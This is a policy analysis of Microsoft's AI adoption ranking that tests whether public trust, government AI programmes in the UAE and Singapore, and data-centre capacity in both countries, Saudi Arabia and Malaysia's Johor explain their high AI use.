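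Ireland, the clearest counterexample, had the lowest trust of all 28 countries but the fourth-highest AI use, and has since risen to third. Among the seven rich countries at the bottom of the table, the rank correlation between trust and use is −0.79, so the less trusting countries tend to use AI more. This does not establish a general rule, because their trust figures span only eight points and the margin of error makes their exact order uncertain.

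Microsoft's average trust figure for Western Europe is plausible. Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Ireland average 27.5 percent, while France, Spain, Italy and Sweden must each have at least 32 percent, because they are not among the six countries that Axios lists as below the United States. But low trust did not keep Ireland out of the top five. Norway, in third place, was not in Edelman's survey, but Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, which summarises a survey with the consulting firm KPMG, lists Norway and Singapore among the advanced economies with comparatively high trust and use. Their rankings therefore fit Microsoft's argument better than Ireland's does.

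India, Nigeria and China are at the top of the table for trust, but their use of AI is low. Lower incomes and poorer internet access explain much of this, and China's usage score may be too low. Edelman surveys people online, so its Indian and Nigerian samples lean towards younger, richer people in cities. Trust can't make up for the lack of an internet connection, but nearly everybody in the UAE has one, so trust might matter more there.

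Some evidence suggests that trust matters to individuals. In October 2025, for *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), Edelman asked people in five countries who used AI less than once a month for their reasons. In the United States, 70 percent cited distrust of AI or concern about their data, and 55 percent cited a lack of interest or opportunity. In the United Kingdom, 55 percent cited distrust or data concerns, and 60 percent cited a lack of interest or opportunity.

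The same poll suggests that using AI also creates trust. In Brazil, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, trust in generative AI was 36 to 45 points higher among people who said it had helped them understand complex ideas than among people who had noticed no effect. High trust in the UAE could therefore be partly a result of high use. Trust also changes quickly. In China it rose from 72 percent in late 2024 to 87 percent a year later, so one survey is weak evidence that a government built up trust over several years.

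People in the UAE also report high trust in institutions generally. Edelman's (2026) index averages trust in business, government, the media and non-governmental organisations. The UAE and China both score 80, Saudi Arabia 73, Singapore 64, Ireland 47 and France 42. *Global trust collapse fuels demand for change*, also by Edelman, reports that trust in government is 82 percent in the UAE, compared with 52 percent worldwide. The UAE's trust in AI may be due more to this general trust than to the actions of the minister for AI. Some respondents may also answer favourably out of caution, because criticising the government can be a crime there.

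### The comparison with Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia also has a state AI programme and a trusting public but does not rank near the top, which suggests that these two factors are not enough to produce very high use. It created a national data and AI authority in 2019 and published a strategy in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. It has a state programme to train one million citizens, and it introduced AI lessons in its schools in the same year as the UAE.

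| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Minister or central authority for AI | 2017 | 2019 |
| National AI strategy | 2017 | 2020 |
| AI lessons in state schools | 2025 | 2025 |
| Trust in institutions, 2026 | 80 | 73 |
| GDP per head | $49,041 | $32,094 |
| AI User Share, first half of 2025 | 59.4% | 23.7% |
| AI User Share, second half of 2025 | 64.0% | 26.2% |

Melbourne Business School lists the UAE and Saudi Arabia among six emerging economies where people consistently report more trust in AI than people in advanced economies do. Yet the UAE's adoption score in Microsoft's ranking was almost two and a half times Saudi Arabia's. Saudi Arabia's score rose 2.5 points in the second half of 2025, one of the ten largest gains, but the UAE's rose more.

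Part of the gap may come from income. Spain, South Korea, Japan and Kuwait have roughly the same GDP per head as Saudi Arabia, and they scored between 19.1 and 41.8 percent. Saudi Arabia is well within that range, so its AI programme has not lifted it above other countries at its income level. The UAE scored far above countries with a GDP per head similar to its own.

Microsoft's scaling for phone use could explain another part of the gap between the UAE and Saudi Arabia. MobiLoud's figures imply a mobile ratio of 2.3 for Saudi Arabia, so its score of 26.2 percent corresponds to about 8 percent of people using AI on a computer. With a ratio of 3.2, the highest estimate for the UAE, the same computer use would give a score of 33 percent, which would close only 7 of the 38 points between the two countries.

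A start two or three years earlier seems too small an advantage to explain a gap this large, since both strategies came before ChatGPT. Policy could still explain the gap if the UAE carried out its plans better, but Microsoft would need to measure that separately, for example by counting how many people used AI in public services, rather than infer it from the country's high score.

Among the other Gulf states, Qatar published an AI strategy in 2019 and scored 38.3 percent, while Oman scored 24.2 percent and Kuwait 19.1 percent, according to Middle East AI News. These countries differ in income, population and kinds of work as well as in policy, and there are too few of them to separate the effect of policy from the others. Qatar's score shows that a national strategy is not enough to produce a score like the UAE's. The UAE might still have scored lower without its strategy, because policy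 may work only in combination with conditions such as a large number of office jobs or English as a common language.

Microsoft makes the problem worse by starting with the top-ranked country and looking for things that country had done to explain its position. It could have made a similar list for almost any government that had been active in AI, and it did so for South Korea when that country's score rose.

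Comparisons within the UAE would be more informative. Microsoft already estimates AI use for every American county. If it did the same for the seven emirates, it could check whether use grows faster in Abu Dhabi, whose government is training its staff and working with OpenAI, than in emirates without such programmes. It could also check whether AI use rises more among people who complete Microsoft's courses than among similar people still waiting for a place.

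## Government policy in Singapore

When Microsoft published its first ranking, it attributed the UAE's and Singapore's lead to "long-term investment in digital connectivity and skills", according to *AI diffusion* (Combs, 2025). Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, gave much the same explanation in Singapore in May 2026. He said that Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Europe had built infrastructure quickly and had comparatively high AI use, according to *AI likely to create even wider gaps* (FutureCIO, 2026). Japan is an odd example because its score is below the Global North average.

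Neither explanation specifies a Singaporean policy or how many people it reached, but government documents allow a rough check. Singapore has 6.11 million people, of whom probably about 4.5 million are of working age, so one percentage point is about 45,000 people. Income does not explain about 23 points of Singapore's first score. If policy accounts for all of those points, it had led about a million people to start using AI by the middle of 2025.

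### Smart Nation and the two AI strategies

In November 2014, Singapore launched Smart Nation, a programme to spread digital technology through public services, business and daily life. The government expanded Singpass, its digital identity system, and moved many services online, so residents had used digital services for years before ChatGPT was released. People in Denmark had too, and Denmark ranked first in the United Nations' 2024 survey of online government, two places above Singapore. But Denmark's score in the January ranking was less than half of Singapore's.

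Singapore's first national AI strategy followed in 2019 and centred on five projects: freight planning, municipal services, chronic diseases, education and border control. Smart Nation Singapore's *National AI Strategy* attributes about 150 research teams and 900 startups to the country's early investment. This investment helped build an AI industry, but it gave ordinary residents little to use, and ChatGPT was not released until 2022.

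Lawrence Wong, then deputy prime minister, launched Singapore's second AI strategy in December 2023, a year after ChatGPT came out. Malay Mail (2023) reports that the government planned to set up AI centres with companies, attract programmes that support startups and offer AI courses to all public officers. It also wanted 15,000 AI specialists, about 0.3 percent of the working-age population. According to Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB), the government pledged one billion Singapore dollars (S$) over five years for AI research, applications and talent. That is about S$33 per resident a year, slightly more than the price of one month of ChatGPT Plus.

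The Tony Blair Institute's *From Strategy to Synergy* (2023) calls Singapore's first AI strategy "largely successful" because Singapore came third in one international AI index and second in another. Those indexes rate factors such as investment, research and how ready a government is to use AI. A country can do well on all of them, as the United States does, without many of its residents using a chatbot.

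### Training

SkillsFuture, which began in 2015, is the only measure that clearly reached enough people to matter. It subsidises adult education and gives citizens a S$500 credit at age 25 to spend on a wide range of courses, according to Singapore's Ministry of Education (2025). More than half of eligible citizens aged 30 to 75 have used their credit, according to SkillsFuture Singapore's *More Than 1 in 2 Eligible Singaporeans Aged 30-75 Utilised SkillsFuture Credit* (2026). That is probably more than a million people.

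Most people who used the SkillsFuture credit did not study AI. Their most popular subjects in 2025 were information and communications, food and beverages, and security work. The credit also excludes foreigners, who make up 40 percent of the population. SkillsFuture may have made many citizens more comfortable with computers, but nobody seems to have checked whether people who used the credit are more likely to use AI than people who did not.

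The Singapore Ministry of Education's *Take-Up Rate of Skillsfuture-Supported AI-Related Training Course* (2026) reports that more than 105,000 people took 137,000 places on about 1,600 subsidised AI courses in 2025. The ministry sets no target for how many workers should take one.

It is probably a coincidence that these 105,000 people equal about 2.3 percent of the working-age population and that Singapore's score rose by 2.3 points in the second half of 2025. Many people who sign up for an AI course already use AI, and some of the 105,000 took theirs in the first half of the year. Others enrolled late because a special top-up to the credit expired on 31 December, and SkillsFuture Singapore says more people used their credit in December than in an average month earlier in the year.

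The TechSkills Accelerator, a programme for current and aspiring technology workers, is older and larger. Since 2016 it has taught technology skills to more than 440,000 people, nearly a tenth of the working-age population, and placed more than 24,300 in technology jobs, according to *National AI Impact Programme* (2026) by Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information. But people who choose such training would probably have tried ChatGPT anyway, so the programme's effect on the score is likely much smaller than its size suggests.

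The government judges its longer courses by whether people find jobs. According to Singapore's Ministry of Education (2026), 44 percent of 8,000 people who completed a technology career-change course between June 2022 and March 2025 found new work within six months. The ministry generally does not track job outcomes for shorter courses. These data do not show whether the courses lead people to start using AI.

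Microsoft credits training for Singapore's lead and, as in the UAE, is a partner in that training. In March 2024, Microsoft signed agreements to help 2,000 small firms adopt AI over three years and to teach AI skills to up to 100,000 union members, according to the Economic Development Board (EDB). The agreements came early enough to have affected Singapore's first score, but these numbers are targets and don't show how many firms and union members have taken part.

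Training expanded again in 2026. The government plans to train 100,000 workers, starting with accountants and lawyers, to be "AI bilingual", meaning skilled both in their own profession and in using AI for it. Liew (2026) reports in *PA to roll out $7 beginner-friendly AI courses in November* that the People's Association, a public body that runs community centres, was due to start 25 short AI courses for beginners that month, at S$7 each, on topics including photo editing and travel planning. These courses are more likely than professional training to attract people who have never used AI, but they are partly for pensioners, and Microsoft does not count anyone over 64.

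### Free subscriptions to paid AI tools

Singapore has introduced a version of the free access to paid chatbots that news sites wrongly reported in the UAE. In November 2025, a member of parliament asked whether citizens could spend their SkillsFuture credit on AI subscriptions. The Ministry of Education replied in *Expanding SkillsFuture Credit Eligibility for Subscription to AI Productivity Tools* (2025) that the credit pays for courses, some of which include premium tools. Four months later, the government announced that people who took selected AI courses would get six months of free access to a paid tool. Tan See Leng, then the manpower minister, compared becoming fluent in AI to learning a language, which takes regular practice, according to The Star's *Singaporeans to receive free premium AI subscriptions from second half of 2026* (2026).

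The scheme started on 16 September 2026. To qualify, a person must:

- be a Singapore citizen aged 18 or over
- attend one of the selected courses, ending on or after that date
- not have claimed a free subscription before

These rules come from Singapore Budget's *Harnessing AI As A Strategic Advantage*. Tan (2026) reports in *Singapore launches over 200 AI courses, new skills centre* that about 30 training providers offer the courses and that the tools to choose from include ChatGPT Plus, Google AI Pro, Manus AI, Microsoft 365 Personal and a Singtel package with six AI tools.

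The scheme's effect on Singapore's score will depend mostly on how many participants are new to AI, since Microsoft counts a person once whether they use the free or the paid version of ChatGPT. If 100,000 people claimed a subscription and a third of them had never used AI, the score would rise by about 0.7 points. The scheme could still be worthwhile if existing users learned to do more with AI, but that would not raise Singapore's score.

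Singapore's government will track how many people claim a subscription, how they use it and whether they continue after the six months, according to the Ministry of Manpower's *Written Answer to PQ on Complimentary Subscription to Premium AI Tools* (2026). It may also survey users about their confidence. To find out how many new users the scheme creates, it would need to ask people whether they used AI before the course.

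Two smaller offers don't depend on this scheme. Union members can claim back half the price of tools such as Claude and ChatGPT from a union training fund, according to HSEU, a health workers' union. In May 2026, Microsoft promised a free year of its office software with Copilot to every student in higher and vocational education, more than 200,000 people. Students make up more than 4 percent of the working-age population, but they are probably also the group with the fewest non-users left.

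### Grants and tax deductions for companies

Most of the 2026 budget's AI measures help companies, not individuals. The Productivity Solutions Grant pays up to half the cost of approved software for small and medium-sized firms. To qualify, a firm must operate in Singapore, have at least 30 percent local ownership, and have either annual revenue of no more than S$100 million or no more than 200 employees. AI tools make up 30 percent of the approved software, and the government wants to raise this to 50 percent.

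Companies can also deduct 400 percent of their AI spending from taxable income, on up to S$50,000 a year, for the tax years 2027 and 2028. The company tax rate is 17 percent, so a firm that spends the full S$50,000 saves S$34,000 in tax, compared with S$8,500 under an ordinary deduction. Firms cannot convert the deduction into cash, according to a Ministry of Finance budget annex, so a startup without taxable profits gets no immediate benefit.

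The government also wants to help 10,000 firms adopt AI over three years, equivalent to less than 4 percent of the country's more than 280,000 small and medium-sized firms. The Champions of AI program offers large companies long-term plans, expert help and staff training. In *Singapore unveils new initiatives to help companies harness AI*, Subhani (2026) reports that the program's first 24 members include the bank DBS, Singapore Airlines and the phone company Singtel, and that more than 280 small businesses took part in pilot workshops on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

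Support for companies can increase AI use in two ways. Employees may start using a chatbot because their employer provides it, which raises the country's score if the chatbot is one of the 19 services Microsoft counts. Companies may also build AI into their products or services, which usually doesn't raise the score. Teo (2026), the minister for digital development and information, gives an example of the second in *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Committee of Supply Debate 2026*. Durian Memories, a fruit seller with one shop, used an AI chatbot to answer customers' questions, and its peak sales rose by 30 percent. Microsoft's statistics don't count customers as AI users for using that chatbot.

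The government can't yet say how much it has spent on support for building AI capability. The Ministry of Manpower's *Written Answer to PQ on AI Capability Building Support* (2026) explains that Champions of AI and similar schemes are too new for meaningful figures, and that broader grants often pay for AI as part of a larger project.

### Civil servants and schools

Singapore's public officers have had their own AI assistant, Pair, since 2023. It helps them draft, summarise and look for ideas, and its safeguards let them work with some government information they could not paste into a public chatbot. Lee (2026) reports in *AI innovation should be measured by impact on people* that, at the United Nations in September 2026, Teo presented the civil service's use of AI as a way to help both officers and citizens.

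The public service employs about 150,000 people, or slightly more than 3 percent of the working-age population. Even if all of them had started using AI because of their employer, they would account for only about a seventh of the 23-point gap that income doesn't explain. Microsoft probably doesn't count visits to Pair, so an officer who uses only Pair would be missing from the score.

Schools have a similarly small effect, because most schoolchildren are under 15 and the national online platform that state schools use, the Student Learning Space, is not a general chatbot. Its AI features adapt exercises to a pupil or comment on written answers. Personalised learning was one of the five projects in the 2019 strategy, and HR Asia's *Singapore aims to become the place where world’s best AI talents gather* mentions plans from 2023 to bring more AI tools into schools. These plans came before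 the first ranking, unlike those in the UAE.

### Voluntary rules for AI

Singapore has no general AI law. Instead, the government publishes voluntary guidance for companies. It released the first Model AI Governance Framework in 2019, a version for generative AI in 2024, and one for AI agents in 2026. The 2026 framework, which Teo calls the first of its kind from any government, advises organisations on how to keep people in control of systems that act more independently.

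AI Verify is a testing tool that turns this kind of guidance into checks. A company runs technical tests on its own AI system and answers questions about how it manages the system, and the tool then produces a report. The checks cover 11 principles, and anyone has been able to use and modify the software since June 2023, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Singapore’s AI strategy 2.0 explained*.

Singapore has binding rules for particular risks. Its data protection law applies to AI companies as it does to others. The Health Sciences Authority applies its medical device rules to AI software that diagnoses or treats patients, and companies need permission to test self-driving vehicles on public roads. A 2024 law prohibits deepfakes of candidates during elections. Teo also said that the government would gradually strengthen safeguards for the most capable models.

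This approach seems unlikely to have produced Singapore's lead. People who ask ChatGPT to improve a job application have probably never heard of AI Verify. Voluntary guidance may make employers more willing to allow AI at work. But light regulation explains the lead no better here than in the UAE, because the scores of Ireland and France have grown faster than Singapore's under the European Union's much stricter rules.

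### Comparing the measures with the scores

| Period | Singapore's score (%) | Change (points) | Measures that began or were new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | – | – | Smart Nation, SkillsFuture, both AI strategies, Pair, AI Verify |
| First half of 2025 | 58.6 | – | – |
| Second half of 2025 | 60.9 | +2.3 | December rush to use expiring credit |
| First quarter of 2026 | 63.4 | +2.5 | Budget announcements, guidance on AI agents |
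| Second quarter of 2026 | 64.3 | +0.9 | Microsoft's offer to students |
| Since July 2026 | not yet published | – | Free subscriptions, first Champions of AI, S$7 courses |

Singapore was already in second place before any of the 2026 measures, so they cannot explain its position. Adoption also did not grow faster when the government stepped up its efforts. In the second quarter of 2026, after the government had made AI a budget priority and created a National AI Council under the prime minister, Singapore's score rose slightly less than the world's and far less than the UAE's.

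Most of the measures had not yet reached anyone, so this doesn't mean they failed. The edition for the last quarter of 2026 will be the first to cover a full quarter of free subscriptions. Even then, a rise in adoption would be hard to attribute to the subscriptions, since ChatGPT and its rivals also keep improving.

The earlier measures are harder to assess because Microsoft has published no score for Singapore from before the second strategy. It is therefore impossible to tell whether AI use rose faster after December 2023 than before. The first score reflects everything that had happened by then, including government policies and the arrival of ChatGPT, as well as any error in the scaling for phones.

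A Fintech News Singapore article on Stanford University's 2026 AI Index draws a stronger conclusion, that Singapore's unusually high use for its income indicates that "government initiatives are critical to accelerating uptake". The figures match Microsoft's, so they are not independent evidence of high use. The reasoning also has a gap, because factors other than policy could explain why Singapore's use is high for its income.

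Older policies unrelated to AI may have mattered more than the AI strategies. For decades, Singapore has taught in English, attracted the regional offices of foreign companies and admitted foreign professionals, which helps explain why so many residents have professional and technical jobs. These policies came early enough to influence AI adoption and affected well over a million people. However, other rich countries also have many office workers, so the policies explain Singapore's high score better than its large lead over Norway.

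### Worries about uneven use and foreign models

Singapore's ministers worry more about who benefits from AI than about how many people use it. Jasmin Lau, the acting manpower minister, warned in November 2026 that uneven adoption could create a "two-speed society", according to *No Asean country has figured out how to manage AI's impact* (See, 2026). Teo similarly expects that, without help, a few leading firms would get far ahead of the many small ones that employ most of the workforce. In 2024, 14.5 percent of small and medium-sized firms used AI, compared with 62.5 percent of larger ones.

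Even firms that use AI may not use it well. In *Adoption is not capability*, Sopri (2026) argues that in many of them the whole capability depends on one person. A Microsoft survey suggests that workers are ahead of their employers. Only 24 percent of AI users in Singapore think their leaders clearly agree on an AI strategy, close to the worldwide figure of 26 percent, according to Xinhua's *Singapore workers among world's most active AI users* (2026). In *Singapore should not focus only on productivity gains from AI*, Kapur (2026), of the Singapore-ETH Centre, a research institute, argues that the long-term benefit depends on how people learn and adopt the technology. Singapore can still rank second because the ranking does not measure how much or how well people use AI.

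The other worry is dependence on foreign technology. As Teo told parliament, only a handful of countries develop the most advanced models, and Singapore is not one of them. Its scheme for free subscriptions relies largely on American products. If their makers raised prices or withdrew from the market, many of Singapore's AI users would have to switch products.

The government has funded a partial alternative, SEA-LION, a family of language models for the languages and cultures of Southeast Asia. Later versions build on models that Google and Alibaba released for others to adapt, so they reduce dependence on foreign models but do not end it. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information says in *MDDI's Response to PQ on the Government's Strategies for Global Leadership* that it combines local capabilities with foreign partners and considers security, resilience and cost as well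 as performance.

*Singapore's AI bet shifts from model race to deployment* (Yu, 2026) describes a strategy that now concentrates on getting companies to use AI and securing reliable access to computing power. This approach makes sense for a country of six million people, which could spend its entire AI budget on a single leading model and still fall behind. Singapore has little land and limits data centre construction, so it may have to rely on other countries for some of its computing power.

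## Data centres in the two countries

The UAE and Singapore have taken opposite approaches to building data centres. The UAE is working on one of the largest data centre complexes outside the United States, while Singapore has restricted new construction since 2019. Singapore can rely on data centres abroad because a chatbot does not have to run in the same country as its users. This raises doubt about whether computing infrastructure, another common explanation for the two countries' lead, accounts for it.

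### What a data centre does for a chatbot

When someone asks ChatGPT a question, their phone or laptop sends the text over the internet to a data centre, a building full of computers with its own power and cooling systems. Almost all the computing happens there. Software splits the text into tokens, which are short words or parts of words. Specialised chips run the tokens through the AI model to calculate the first token of the answer, then the second, and so on. The data centre sends the tokens back as the chips produce them, so the answer appears bit by bit.

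A question and its answer take up a few kilobytes, much less than a photo, so an ordinary internet connection can carry them across an ocean. Distance adds only a short delay. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, and Frankfurt is about 4,800 km from Abu Dhabi, so a signal takes at least 48 milliseconds to make the round trip. Cables don't follow the shortest route, which might bring the delay to a tenth of a second. A chatbot that produces 80 tokens a second needs about five seconds to write 300 words, so moving the computers from Frankfurt to Abu Dhabi would shorten the wait by about 2 percent.

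The usual measure of a data centre's size is the electrical power it can supply, in megawatts (MW). A thousand megawatts make a gigawatt (GW). Text chat needs little power. Google estimated in 2025 that a typical text request to its chatbot Gemini uses 0.24 watt-hours. If the UAE's roughly six million AI users each sent 20 requests a day, they would need about 1.2 MW on average. Long reasoning, video and AI agents use far more energy, but fifty times as much would be only 60 MW. A gigawatt campus must therefore be mainly for other purposes, such as training new models or serving customers abroad.

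### The campus in Abu Dhabi

In May 2025, the presidents of the UAE and the United States attended the unveiling of the UAE–US AI Campus, a planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), work was starting on the first gigawatt, and G42 would lead a group of American partners. The backers presented the campus as a base from which American companies could serve nearly half the world's population.

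The first gigawatt is called Stargate UAE, after the American data centre venture of OpenAI, the software company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Middle East AI News' *Tech leaders unite to build Stargate UAE AI hub* lists those three companies as partners along with G42, the chipmaker Nvidia and the network equipment maker Cisco. Khazna, a G42 data centre company, is the developer. OpenAI and Oracle will operate the computers, according to TechGist Africa's *G42’s Stargate UAE*.

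The project has close ties to the state. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Straits Times. The report puts the cost of the first gigawatt at $30 billion.

Khazna is building Stargate UAE in stages, starting with 200 MW. In October 2025, G42 expected the full gigawatt to take three years, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). By December 2025, a month before Microsoft published its ranking, builders had poured more than 100,000 cubic metres of concrete and expected to finish the first 200 MW in the third quarter of 2026, according to Kamel's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). By June, the target was to have the first stage running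 before the end of the year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi*.

On 8 December 2026, Khazna announced that it had finished the two buildings for the first 200 MW and that the site was entering commissioning, when power, cooling and equipment are tested before normal operation, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Data centres consume power, although the headline of Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, uses the word "generate" for the buildings' 200 megawatts.

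The table shows the main projects in the UAE. Some are separate from the campus, including a 200 MW expansion that Microsoft and G42 announced in November 2025. This expansion is easy to confuse with the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE.

| Project | Companies | Capacity (MW) | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first two buildings | Khazna, OpenAI, Oracle | 200 | Complete, in testing |
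| Stargate UAE, remainder | Khazna, OpenAI, Oracle | 800 | Not yet complete |
| UAE–US AI Campus, remainder | G42 and American partners | 4,000 | Planned |
| Microsoft's expansion | Khazna, Microsoft | 200 | First capacity due by the end of 2026 |
| Ajman data centre | Khazna | 100 | Close to delivery |
| Al-Ain campus | Centix Global AI | 200 | Planned |

Nagraj's article mentions the Ajman project. MEED's *UAE firm plans 200MW AI data centre campus in Al-Ain* (2026) reports that Centix has signed a framework agreement for the Al-Ain campus.

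At full capacity, the 5 GW campus could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). That is close to the 5.6 GW capacity of Barakah, the country's only nuclear power plant. The UAE has the gas, sunshine and empty land to plan on this scale, but the campus would still need a large expansion of the electricity supply.

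### Microsoft's investment and the chip licences

The UAE already had smaller data centres before it agreed to build the campus. Microsoft opened cloud data centres in Abu Dhabi and Dubai in 2019 and began a larger investment programme in 2023. In November 2025, Microsoft put the programme's total at $15.2 billion by the end of 2029 and broke it down as follows:

| Purpose | 2023 to 2025 ($ billion) | 2026 to 2029 ($ billion) |
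|---|---|---|
| Data centres and other AI and cloud infrastructure | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| Stake in G42 | 1.5 | – |
| Local operating costs and cost of goods sold | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Total | 7.3 | 7.9 |

About two thirds of the money is for infrastructure. Nearly a quarter is for running the business and supplying its products, expenses that companies don't usually call investment.

Microsoft owns a stake in G42, the company leading the Abu Dhabi campus, and rents capacity from G42's subsidiary Khazna. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, holds the G42 board seat that comes with the stake.

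Since 2023, American companies have needed a US government licence to export the most advanced AI chips to the UAE, partly because officials feared that China could gain access to them. Under the Biden administration, Microsoft obtained licences that let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the country. The A100 dates from 2020 and is only a unit of measurement here, since many of the actual chips are newer and faster.

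In September 2025, the Trump administration approved licences for the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s in Nvidia's much newer GB300 chips. Fortune's *Microsoft to send Nvidia’s top AI chips to the UAE* (2025), an Associated Press report, contrasts the shipments with President Trump's statement that such chips would not leave the United States.

Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* describes the new licences as nearly tripling Microsoft's computing power in the UAE. By Microsoft's figures, the total would rise from 21,500 chips to 81,900, nearly four times as many. The added chips alone are nearly three times the old stock.

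These licences were for Microsoft. In November 2025, the US government also allowed G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. At roughly 2 kW each, including cooling, those chips would use about 70 MW, so filling Stargate UAE's first 200 MW would take more chips than the approval covers. In return for American technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States, according to The Straits Times.

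The licences limit how many chips companies can install in the UAE, but they don't restrict residents' use of ChatGPT, which runs on chips wherever OpenAI has them. The UAE led the first ranking before the September licences, when Microsoft had about a quarter of the computing power there that the licences would allow.

### Damage during the Iran war

In early March 2026, after the war with Iran began on 28 February, Iranian drones struck data centres in the UAE and Bahrain belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the world's largest cloud company. The Straits Times reports damage to two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that the strikes damaged buildings and cut off power, and that water from firefighting caused more damage.

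AWS divides its cloud in the UAE into three zones so that customers can keep copies of their data in more than one. In September, six months after the strikes, the company said it could not recover data that customers had stored only in one of those zones. Its Bahrain region was effectively offline. Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026) also reports that affected sites in both countries were still out of service.

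Most AWS customers had resumed work by moving their systems to other regions, using backups or data they could still access. This is direct evidence that services for people in the Gulf can run from abroad, though some businesses lost data and moving is expensive.

In April, Iran's armed forces published a video that threatened Stargate UAE and included a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which houses American troops and which Iran had attacked. Emirati officials had begun reviewing their AI infrastructure plans soon after Iran first attacked the Gulf states. Reuters' sources expected the first phase to continue with better protection and the rest to become a network of sites across the country, possibly with some buildings underground or inside mountains. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and the project's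 details were under continuous review.

Microsoft stayed in the Gulf. In September 2026, it announced more than $10 billion of investment in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait by 2030, and more than $400 million for cables across the Middle East, according to Geo News' *Microsoft plans over $10bn Gulf investment with focus on resilience* (2026). Smith would not give figures for individual countries, citing security among other reasons. If the total includes the $7.9 billion already promised to the UAE for 2026 to 2029, a little over $2 billion is left for the other three countries. Warner (2026), in *Microsoft doubles down on investment in the Gulf*, calls the plan a vote of confidence in the region but says it is small compared with global spending on AI.

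By late 2026, the UAE's working capacity consisted of its older commercial data centres, including Microsoft's, and what remained of the AWS region. Even including Stargate UAE's first buildings, which were still being tested, this was a small fraction of the planned 5 GW.

### Rationing in Singapore

Singapore was a major data centre hub long before ChatGPT. Microsoft has run a cloud region there since 2010, and many undersea cables land on the island. By 2024, Singapore had more than 70 data centres with a total capacity of over 1.4 GW, several times the UAE's capacity.

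This growth put pressure on Singapore, a small country that makes nearly all its electricity from imported gas. Data centres used about 7 percent of its electricity in 2020. They also need land, which is scarce there. The original site for the Abu Dhabi campus covers 26 square kilometres, about 3.5 percent of Singapore's area.

In 2019, Singapore's government stopped releasing state land for new data centres and paused new ones on land it had already leased out. Approved projects could continue, so capacity kept growing for a while. The government ended the pause in January 2022 and replaced it with a competition for a fixed amount of power. Companies apply for a share, and officials choose the proposals with the greatest economic benefits and the least harm to the climate.

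| Step | Date | New capacity (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Pause on new data centres | 2019 to January 2022 | – |
| First competition | July 2022, winners in July 2023 | About 80 |
| Green Data Centre Roadmap | May 2024 | At least 300 |
| Jurong Island data centre park | Announced in October 2025 | Up to 700 |
| Second competition | Opened in December 2025 | At least 200 |

More than 20 companies and groups entered the first competition. The four winners were Microsoft, the American data centre company Equinix, the Chinese data centre company GDS, and a partnership between AirTrunk, an Australian data centre company, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Progress after the award was slow. Equinix, for example, planned to open its 20 MW site in early 2027, more than three years after it won.

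Under the 2024 roadmap, Singapore offers the industry at least 300 MW in the near term, and more to operators that use low-carbon energy. It also wants existing data centres to waste less power. Engineers measure this by dividing a site's total electricity use by the amount its computers use. A ratio of 1.3 means that cooling and other equipment use 0.3 watts for every watt of computing. The goal is for every data centre in the country to reach 1.3 or less within ten years. Running the rooms warmer would help, since cooling takes a lot of energy in a tropical climate.

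The second competition has stricter conditions. New sites must reach a ratio of 1.25 at full load, and at least half of their power must come from approved green sources. Companies had until 31 March 2026 to apply.

Singapore's largest planned data centre project is on Jurong Island, the country's centre for oil refining and chemicals. The government has set aside about 20 hectares there for a low-carbon data centre park of up to 700 MW, equal to half of the country's 2024 capacity. The figures in the table probably overlap, because winners of a competition could build on the island. Even without any overlap, the total would be 1,280 MW, about a quarter of the Abu Dhabi plan.

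### The overflow into Johor

Companies that could not build in Singapore found land, power and lower costs in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait. Johor had about 10 MW of data centre capacity in 2021. By 2024, the total was more than 1 GW, including projects still under construction or only committed to. Without the restrictions in Singapore, part of that growth would probably have happened there.

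A data centre in Johor 60 km from Singapore adds less than a millisecond to a reply, which makes no practical difference. A company can therefore keep sensitive systems in Singapore and run others in Johor, as long as the rules allow its data to leave the country.

Johor also restricts new data centres, to protect water and electricity supplies. By late 2024, a state committee had rejected about 30 percent of the applications it had examined.

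Malaysia's AI User Share in the January ranking was 19.7 percent, above the world figure of 16.3 percent but less than a third of Singapore's. Vietnam, a poorer country without a comparable boom in data centre construction, scored 23.5 percent. Malaysia's new data centres do not make ChatGPT easier to access there than in Vietnam, and foreign companies use much of Johor's capacity to serve customers elsewhere.

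Malaysia's data centre boom is recent and might still raise AI use there over time by creating technical jobs or attracting companies that train their staff. But a data centre employs few people once it is running. Even 10,000 jobs would be less than 0.1 percent of Malaysia's working-age population.

### Testing the link between capacity and use

Microsoft's figures are the simplest evidence against a strong link between data centre capacity and AI use. The United States and China have most of the world's capacity but rank only 24th and 61st in use. Middle East AI News' *UAE leads world in AI adoption rates* notes that Microsoft concluded in its first report that adoption can be high even without data centres.

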